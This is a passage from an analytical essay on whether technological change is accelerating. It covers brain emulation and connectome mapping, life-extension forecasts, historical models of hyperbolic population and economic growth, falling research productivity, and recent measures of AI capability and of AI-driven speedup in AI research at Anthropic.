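There is also no evidence yet of an escalating loop in which people with implants design better implants. Currently, AI is improving the implants. Card and colleagues kept the same electrodes in the man's brain but replaced their decoder with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The median wait for a finished sentence fell from 2.7 seconds to 1.8.

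## Brain emulation and life extension in the laboratory

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain in a computer, rather than add a device to a living brain as an implant does. Life extension would keep people in their bodies but remove the limit aging puts on their lifespan. Either emulation or life extension would change the nature of human life. So far, researchers have mapped the nervous systems of worms and flies and begun testing treatments for some diseases of old age.

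### Scan, build, run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the task into three steps:

1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope.
2. **Build a model.** Software traces every nerve cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the contacts through which one cell signals to another) and estimates how each part behaves.
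3. **Run the model.** A computer updates the state of every part from moment to moment, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

A brain emulation has to work for the same reasons as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if you asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

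Sandberg and Bostrom's plan requires a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others, but no theory of how brains think. It also assumes what physicists call scale separation, meaning that details below some size can be left out. Computers have this property, so a program can imitate an old computer without tracking its electric currents. Turbulent water lacks it, because the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation is infeasible if the brain also lacks this property. Most experts at their 2007 workshop thought a model would need to include at least the firing of individual nerve cells, and perhaps the currents and chemistry inside them.

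### Wiring maps from worm to human

A connectome is a complete map of the nerve cells and synapses in a nervous system. Researchers have finished connectomes only for small animals.

| Map | Nerve cells | Synapses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, 1986 | 300 | About 5,000 | Whole nervous system |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Whole brain |
| Male fruit fly, 2026 | Over 166,000 | 125 million | Brain and nerve cord |
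| Mouse, 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2 percent of the brain |

The worm map took 15 years and combined several animals. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the male fly map that Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published in September is the largest by number of nerve cells. The mouse fragment has about four times as many synapses, but software detected them, and people have checked only a small fraction of the cells.

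The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, and a whole brain is roughly 1.4 million times larger. The sample contains about 16,000 nerve cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

People cannot check a map of a whole human brain by hand. The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account by MRC LMB, a British laboratory that took part. At the same rate per cell, mapping the 86 billion nerve cells of a human brain would take about 23 million years.

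Costs have fallen a good deal, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one nerve cell cost $16,500 in the worm and about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per cell, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price fell 165-fold in about 40 years, halving every five and a half years. If that continued, a human brain would cost $1 billion in about 70 years. Progress could be slower, because mammals' nerve cells are larger and harder to trace, or faster, because the latest AI tools have reduced important tracing errors at least tenfold.

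Storage is a similar problem. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, but they would still need about 20 million drives.

Running a brain emulation looks easier than mapping the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse nerve cell takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the combined memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips they use for comparison. Moving data between that many chips would be harder than providing the memory, and more detailed cells would need more memory.

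All these obstacles concern timing, because preserved tissue does not have to be kept alive and laboratories can take as long as they need and work on many slices at once. Sandberg used a 2014 model of the timeline to estimate a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Feasibility depends more on the second step, turning a map into a model.

### Why a wiring map is not a working emulation

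A wiring map records how many synapses connect one cell to another. It leaves out, among other things, how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and how readily each cell fires (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

These missing details can change what a circuit does. Suppose a cell receives five synapses from cell A and five from cell B, and fires when its total input reaches 10. If each synapse contributes 2, either A or B alone can make it fire. If each contributes 1, the cell fires only when both are active. The two circuits have identical wiring maps but compute different things.

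Some signals don't follow the wiring. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate single cells in a worm's head and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of cells, and the signals often differed from what they would expect based on the wiring, because nerve cells also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has genes for more than 300 signaling molecules in one class of these chemicals.

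Scientists have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans's nervous system for 40 years, but no one has faithfully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but it has yet to match the real animal's full behavior, including learning. A 2024 model also reproduced the worm's zigzag path.

The worm project's slow progress is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because the project lacked data about nerve cell activity as well as a good model. Researchers could not control worm nerve cells with light until 2005, and even now they have recorded only about half of the cells at once. We therefore can't tell whether the worm's brain is impossible to emulate or just hasn't been measured well enough. A worm model that learned as real worms do, and responded correctly when researchers switched off cells it had not been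 fitted to, would be strong evidence that emulation is feasible.

Physical limits may prevent researchers from ever recording all the nerve cells in a mammal's brain. Even recordings of a million cells in a mouse cover only about 1 percent of its brain. Without complete recordings, engineers would have to infer how each cell behaved in life from its shape and chemistry after death. Nobody can yet do this reliably, even in small animals, where researchers could check the results against recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to solve the problem in small animals first.

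### A simulated fly that finds its food

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory cells.
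2. A model based on the female fly's connectome calculates how the rest of the brain responds.
3. The activity of a few cells that normally carry commands to the body sets the fly's speed and direction, or starts grooming or feeding.
4. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the body's joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

Much of the behavior came from outside the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 command cells of this kind, but Eon used a handful, and the team set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The fly's simulated vision had little effect on its behavior, and the model mostly lacked learning, hunger and hormones.

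A virtual animal can walk even when its brain model is wrong, as Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed about two weeks after Eon's announcement. The team gave a virtual fly the worm's 300-cell connectome as its brain and used a trained neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another researcher who suspects that a randomly wired network could do the same. It also reports that Eon used the same training technique, deep reinforcement learning, although Eon's own account describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the walking is not good evidence that Eon's brain model is accurate. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, agreed that it was not a full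 copy of a fly.

An earlier study by Shiu and others is better evidence, even though its model had no body. The team gave every cell the same electrical properties and set the strength of the synapses with a single number, found by trial and error. With so little tuning, the model's results depended mostly on the wiring, and it still reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. Some of a fly's behavior therefore seems to follow from its wiring.

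Conclusions about people are harder to draw. As Mineault points out, wiring is much the same from fly to fly and drives much of what the brain does, whereas learning does more to shape the mammalian cortex. A person who wanted to survive as an emulation would care most about what they had learned, including their memories. Eon's fly can't show whether a scan preserves any of that. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species from one that retains most of an individual's memories and skills. Eon's fly has not met even the easier criterion, which requires the full range of normal behavior and learning.

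After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One showed a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker said it had been trained too heavily on one song and could not play others.

### One scan, many workers

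A successful human emulation would probably speed further change. The brain has to be scanned only once, so even if the scan cost $8.6 trillion, a million copies would cost less than $9 million each, plus the computers to run them. If the copies were good engineers, they could design cheaper computers and better emulation software, which would allow more copies.

The effect would be smaller if other AI could already do the same work more cheaply. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that AI might overtake emulation. In that case, the main reason to emulate people might be to preserve them. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned backup copies and "digital immortality" as possible benefits, but left open whether an emulation would be the same person or only a very similar one. People who want to go on living in their own bodies would need medicine to stop or reverse aging.

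### Kurzweil's date for the end of aging

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes. Someone who expects to live another 22 years would then still expect at least 22 more a year later. Each treatment only has to keep people alive until the next one arrives, so no single treatment has to stop aging.

Kurzweil expects people to defeat aging by about 2032, according to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026). He doesn't claim that anyone will be immortal, because accidents, violence and infections would still kill people. He is optimistic because AI can search millions of possible drugs, suggest what they should target and simulate some of their effects, whereas researchers can test only a limited number in a laboratory.

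Bostrom gives a life expectancy of a thousand years for people who keep a 20-year-old's risk of death. That risk is roughly one in 1,000 per year, and if it never changes, average remaining life is one divided by the risk, or roughly 1,000 years. Half of these people would die within about 690 years, and about 37 percent would live beyond 1,000.

But treating diseases would not be enough to produce such lives. The next table assumes that a 60-year-old has a 1 percent yearly risk of death and that the risk doubles every eight years, roughly as in rich countries.

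| What medicine achieves for 60-year-olds | Average years left |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 22 |
| Halves the risk of death at every later age | 29 |
| Makes the risk double every 16 years instead of every 8 | 32 |
| Cuts the risk at every later age by 90 percent | 45 |
| Keeps the risk at 1 percent permanently | 100 |
| Returns the risk to a 20-year-old's and keeps it there | 1,000 |

Even preventing nine out of ten deaths at every age would raise the average age at death only to about 105, because the risk of death would keep doubling as people aged. Stopping aging at 60 would raise the average to 160, still far below the 500 years in Bostrom's definition of a posthuman condition. To pass that threshold, medicine would have to reverse aging in older people as well as stop it.

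Under the same assumptions, death rates at every age would have to fall by roughly 8 percent a year to reach escape velocity, where a person's risk of dying stays level as they age. Death rates would then fall by more than half every decade, and this would have to continue for as long as people wanted to keep living.

### Treatments for old age, so far

Some researchers are testing partial reprogramming, which tries to restore youthful features to old or damaged cells without changing their type. Others are developing drugs that target biological processes linked to aging. Gefen reports that most of this work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human research, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age rather than general rejuvenation. Success against one disease could be very valuable but have little effect on the table, because people saved from that disease would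 keep aging and die of something else.

It is also hard to prove quickly that a treatment works. Suppose that in early 2027 doctors began giving 1,000 people aged 60 a treatment that stopped aging completely, and compared them with 1,000 untreated people of the same age. At the death rates in the table, about 49 treated and 61 untreated people would have died by early 2032. A gap that small could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference would be clear, but the trial would have to begin almost immediately with a treatment that nobody is known to have. Researchers could look for earlier signs, such as changes in blood or muscle strength, but they would need evidence that those signs predict longer life.

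AI can speed up the search for a drug, but researchers must still wait just as long to see how people age. Simulations might eventually replace some of that waiting, but models of whole animals are still far from complete. Eon's simulated fly, for example, mostly lacks hormones and does not age.

These are strong reasons to doubt the date of 2032, but much weaker reasons to doubt that aging can ever be controlled. Every baby grows from cells produced by older parents, so living matter can renew itself from one generation to the next. Renewing a living adult's body without destroying the brain connections that hold their memories is harder, and no treatment has yet shown that it is possible.

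Longer lives might speed technological change a little by increasing the number of people who can do research. A stable population equals the number of births per year times the average lifespan. With about 130 million births a year, roughly today's number, and an average lifespan of 1,000 years, the population would approach 130 billion, about 16 times its present size. But that would take thousands of years, and people who expected to live so long might have fewer children or have them later. The number of emulated workers, by contrast, could grow as fast as people built computers to run them.

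## What the history of growth and invention shows

If larger populations produce more inventions, and those inventions let the same land feed more people, growth should speed up over the centuries, even without longer lives or computers. World population and output have the longest records available for testing whether change escalates.

### A formula that reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found

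N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before mid-November 2026. Each time half of the remaining time passes, population doubles. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, and so on. By the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population should have been doubling every six months.

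Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster's team supposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve everyone's chances. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

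| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Writers disagree about when population stopped following the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the divergence began soon after 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident in the late 1970s. A historian told Gibbs that the formula stayed accurate until about 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994.

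These dates are compatible because the growth rate fell below the curve's rate before the population fell below the curve's total. On the curve, growth rises from 1.6 percent a year in the mid-1960s to 1.9 percent in the mid-1970s and 2.4 percent in the mid-1980s. Actual growth peaked at about 2 percent in the 1960s and fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s. But the population was already larger than the formula gave, so the curve did not overtake it until about 1994.

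Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. According to Shendruk, the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some kind of social or biological control to limit population. Whatever he believed, the formula gave good forecasts for more than thirty years and was then wrong by a factor of almost six within another thirty.

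Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the fit with data up to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and points to 2030, but the data have bent away from it since 2000. Yakovenko therefore forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead. That already looks too low, because the world had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and was adding about 70 million a year, a rate at which it would pass his maximum by about 2026.

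Similar extrapolations have produced other dates that have since passed. Fisher and Severini report that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *A Compact Mathematical Model*, the same kind of curve, fitted to world output from the year 1 to 1973, reaches infinity on July 23, 2005.

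### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had a curve but no economic theory to explain it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one with two assumptions. Every person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. And for most of history, people had more children whenever better technology made food plentiful, until incomes fell back to the level at which population stopped growing. Population therefore grew only as fast as technology allowed. Together, these assumptions give

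growth rate of population = constant × population

which is the simplest hyperbolic rule.

The economist Michael Kremer tested the rule on population estimates for 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. By this rule, growth should have been about 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s and 2.3 percent in the 1980s, but it was 2.0 and 1.8 percent.

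Kremer explained the recent slowdown with a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to new technology, so incomes rise slowly. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children. Inventions then raise incomes instead of population, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology.

Population and technology could have grown together for some other reason, so Kremer also looked at regions that had been cut off from one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania lacked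 Australian tools such as the boomerang and the bone needle, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model combines three exponential "modes" and allows each transition between them to be sharp or gradual.

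| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

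The 6.3-year figure is the doubling time that industry would eventually reach by itself. Hanson took the actual doubling time around 2000 to be about 15 years, because the transition was still under way. Growth should have reached the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 percent a year, at the transition's halfway point in 2020, but world output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year this century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise concludes that growth over the last half-century has fallen well short of the long-term trend.

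Hanson forecasts another jump in the growth rate by extrapolating from the last two. Farming doubled output 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Another jump of 144 times would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to 16 days, and one of 246 times would cut it to 9 days. The timing is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as either earlier mode, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of comparing the modes give dates between 2067 and 2120. These estimates rest on a tiny sample of two past transitions.

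Both readings also depend on weak data. Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, and researchers have few independent estimates. DeLong (1998), the source of most of Hanson's figures, built a series of world output on Kremer's population numbers and, for early periods, estimated income per person from population growth. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Angus Maddison's widely used series relies heavily, for all dates before 1500, on the same source that supplied most of Kremer's early figures. Because the output estimates are partly derived from the population estimates, a curve that fits both has not passed two independent tests.

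In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel argued that ancient data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. These figures imply that average annual growth rose from about 0.04% before the year 1 to 0.07% after it. If the true middle figure were twice as high, growth would instead have slowed to about 0.03%.

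| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 0.031% | 0.116% |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 340 million | 0.044% | 0.029% |

With Kremer's figure, growth doubled. With half as many people it almost quadrupled, and with twice as many it slowed down.

Researchers who use long-run population data disagree about whether growth changed around the Industrial Revolution. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three periods of hyperbolic growth and no takeoff at the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko finds that the rate of population growth quadrupled around 1693 and credits the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Kremer looked for a break in 1800 and found one only when he left out the data after 1960.

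A modeler who replied to Garfinkel's post agreed that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal debate. He also pointed out that any curve fits the data if every departure from it counts as an error. A real test must therefore specify what kinds of error are likely, such as whether the effects of a plague disappear within a decade or last for centuries.

The acceleration is clear even though the data are poor. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC and by 2 percent a year in the 1960s, almost 3,000 times as fast. Plausible errors in the early estimates could not explain a difference that large.

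The two readings lead to different forecasts. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post based on DeLong's figures, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

If growth has accelerated smoothly, the years since 1975 are an interruption. If acceleration stopped because richer people have fewer children, it should resume once growth again produces more researchers, whether people or machines. The growth rate would then climb over several doublings, giving some warning. If growth has instead jumped between separate modes, a long period of steady growth is not surprising. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that this reading raises the question of whether a still faster mode is possible.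 The curve alone cannot show when such a mode would arrive, and the warning could be short. In one of Hanson's scenarios, the new mode raises the growth rate by only 6 percent in the first year that anyone could notice it, for example from 3 percent to about 3.2. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

In a 2020 article for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, David Roodman built on the work of von Foerster, Kremer and Hanson to develop another model of accelerating growth. He acknowledged the recent slowdown, but observed that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. In his view, nobody can be sure whether the current one will end the same way.

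### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil explains acceleration with his "law of accelerating returns." Each method of doing something follows an S-curve, and by the time it levels off, a better method has appeared and takes over. Together, the S-curves form a longer curve that keeps rising.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy in 49 machines built over the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The upward trend continued through every change of technology and even steepened. This is evidence that the end of one technology need not end progress in its field. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend.

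However, a chain of S-curves can produce almost any overall shape. Suppose that each new method makes computers ten times better. If each one takes ten years, growth is exponential. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last, infinitely many methods fit into 50 years. If each takes 50 percent longer than the last, progress keeps slowing. The overall shape depends on how soon each successor arrives, and nothing about S-curves guarantees that one will.

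Kurzweil applied the law far beyond computing. He wrote in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have reached that number by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. A steady doubling gives about 14,800 years. Both numbers are hard to check because there is no unit for progress in general. Computer speed can be measured, but comparing printing with the World Wide Web means judging how much each counts. Fisher and Severini add that he later extended the law back to the Big Bang and described the spread of order as the purpose of technological change, which led critics to accuse him of arguing like a believer.

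The forecaster Theodore Modis objected that the whole chain may itself be one large S-curve. Sandberg lists him among the writers who equate the singularity with the midpoint of such a curve. One reason to expect this is that the number of useful facts about nature may be limited. As people discover more of them, the rest become harder to find.

A single ordinary S-curve doesn't fit the past, though. The percentage growth rate on such a curve is highest at the beginning and then falls. Yakovenko points out that population's growth rate instead rose for thousands of years, so population grew faster than an exponential. Modis's objection is more plausible in a weaker form, in which growth accelerates for a long time and then levels off. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a population curve that does this, rising like a hyperbola and then flattening. Yakovenko finds that its details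 do not match the data, but population growth has clearly passed its fastest point.

Nobody can tell from a rising curve where it will level off. Modis's own S-curve for internet use leveled off too low, and such errors are easy to make. Suppose that 10 percent of people use a new device in one year, 25 percent five years later, and 45 percent five years after that. The only S-curve through these three points levels off at 68 percent. But a survey could easily be off by four percentage points, and if the last figure is 49 percent instead of 45, the S-curve levels off at 92 percent.

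### When ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known example, which Thorstad cited, is computer chips. The work needed to double chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

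Chips improved as quickly as they did because companies kept hiring more researchers. If the number of researchers had stayed the same and all else had been equal, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about 10 times between 1971 and 2014, instead of 21. Chips in 2014 would have held about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, rather than millions of times as many.

The number of researchers behind this progress cannot grow forever, since it cannot exceed the population. In Jones's growth equation, which Kremer also discusses, technology can grow at a steady rate only while the number of researchers also grows. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year and technology improves by 1 percent a year as a result. The table shows what would happen to technology, starting at 1, if the number of researchers kept growing, stayed constant or began to shrink.

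| Number of researchers from now on | Technology after 100 years | Technology after 1,000 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3 percent a year | 2.7 | 22,026 | None |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 3.1 | None |
| Shrinks by 1 percent a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves in 33 years and falls to a quarter of a percent after a century. If the number shrinks, technology never becomes 60 percent better than it is today, even though research never completely stops.

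The last row is a problem for Bostrom's completion conjecture, which assumes only that development efforts do not effectively cease. In that row, people do some research in every century, yet technology still reaches a plateau. One could reply that efforts that dwindle toward nothing have effectively ceased, but that makes the condition harder to meet than it sounds. A society could fail to meet it just by having fewer children, without a catastrophe or a ban.

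Yakovenko quotes a 2024 newspaper report that the world's birth rate would soon fall below the level that keeps population constant, if it hadn't already. Even then, the number of researchers could keep growing for a long time, because only a small share of people do research and many talented people in poor countries never get the chance. If 1 person in 1,000 does research now, raising that to 1 in 100 would multiply the number of researchers by ten. But at 3 percent growth a year, that would take only about 78 years, after which the number could grow no faster than the population unless the share kept rising.

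Machines that do research would remove this limit, because growth in output could again increase the number of researchers, as growth in food once did. History makes such acceleration more credible, since a similar feedback loop seems to have operated for thousands of years. But that loop relied on people, who could do any kind of human work by about age twenty, and machines would need the same breadth to replace them fully.

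## What AI and the economy show so far

If AI has begun to replace the researchers that growth depends on, there should be some sign of it by late 2026. The evidence comes from the abilities of AI systems, the speed of AI research, and the economy as a whole. AI could improve quickly without helping to improve itself, and it could speed up its own improvement for years before national income noticeably changed.

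### A straight line with a bend in it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A straight line on this index does not mean that AI's abilities grow linearly, because the scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains. Epoch AI sets one 2024 model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between models is meaningful. As with chess ratings, a steady gain in points could be an exponential gain on another measure.

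A change in the slope is more informative. Using scores up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and dated the change to April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, with a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, although several curves fitted almost as well. If the two lines are right, progress sped up once, because of a new method, whereas escalating change would make the slope keep increasing.

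The trend may have bent a second time in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174. The earlier trend pointed to 168 by then, with a 90 percent range from 164.5 to 174.1, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend but still just inside the range. At the start of September, however, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten June's record of 162.5, which was almost three points below the trend. Someone judging by the latest models would have seen a slowdown in August and an acceleration in November.

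### A proof that nobody has read

The most striking results are in mathematics. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, The Decoder reports that one of Anthropic's models scored below 10 percent in early 2026. By midyear, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher. A test like this soon stops being useful for measuring acceleration because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

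In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

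According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search for a proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026).

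The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman had argued in October that such feats would not establish an intelligence explosion. He wrote that present systems pursue goals that people set, whereas the great advances in science came from new concepts, and that nobody can write down a target that would lead a program to discover calculus. The Riemann proof does not settle whether he is right about concepts, because nobody can tell how new its ideas are until somebody understands it. But an intelligence explosion may not require new concepts of that kind. Much of the work of improving AI is writing code, running experiments and finding small gains in efficiency, and a system could speed that up a great deal without inventing anything like calculus.

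Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. The proof is strong evidence that AI can now do intellectual work that people had failed to do for 167 years. Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development requires looking inside the companies that build it.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most thorough look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that on well-specified tasks, the company's models have probably been improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer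 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less specialized for tests than its rivals' are.

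METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

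Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had its own reasons to be cautious about the figure of two, since its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

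### Eight times the code

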